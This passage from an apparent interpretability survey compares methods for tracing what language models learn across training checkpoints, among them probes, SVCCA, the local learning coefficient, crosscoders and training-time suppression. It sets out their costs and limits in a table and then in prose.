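| Probe | for every property | activations with labels | properties without labels; whether the network uses the property | 10 to 60 minutes per probe on BERT, for each property and checkpoint | only together with changes to the activations |
| SVCCA, linear CKA | none, or one set to train a tagger | two sets of activations for the same text | weak directions; which property changed | one pass of the text through each checkpoint | no |
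| Local learning coefficient | none | the loss at the weights with the loss nearby | which ability changed, and where in the network | many training-like steps per checkpoint | no |
| Concept Energy | for every property | loss gradients with a probe's directions | the same as for probes, except that it detects ongoing pressure from the loss | probes, control probes and gradients | no |
| Crosscoder | none to find features, but somebody has to name them | activations or weights of several checkpoints | whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct; checkpoints left out | about 12 hours on one A100 chip for three checkpoints of a 1B model | partly, by removing features |
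| Suppression during training | parsed text, for attention structure | runs with and without the structure | side effects of the penalty | one pretraining run per setting and seed | yes |

With a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance and finds out when in training it appears. The coefficient shows that something changed at a certain step, but the researcher then has to find out what, often with a probe or a behavioural test. Crosscoder features get their names only after somebody has read examples of them, and two readers may choose different names. Probe scores are also easier to compare between runs and model sizes, because researchers can test every network for the same property, such as whether a word is a noun, while each new crosscoder produces a new list of features.

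Probes can't discover a property that nobody has labelled, and a steady probe score can hide a change in the cues behind it, as it did for verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Probes also can't show what a property contributes to the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues needed new pretraining runs to show that, and such runs are affordable for a BERT but rarely for a 7B model. For larger models, the realistic substitute is to change the activations of saved checkpoints, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did. This tests how a checkpoint uses a property it already has, but not whether the network needed that property to learn anything else.
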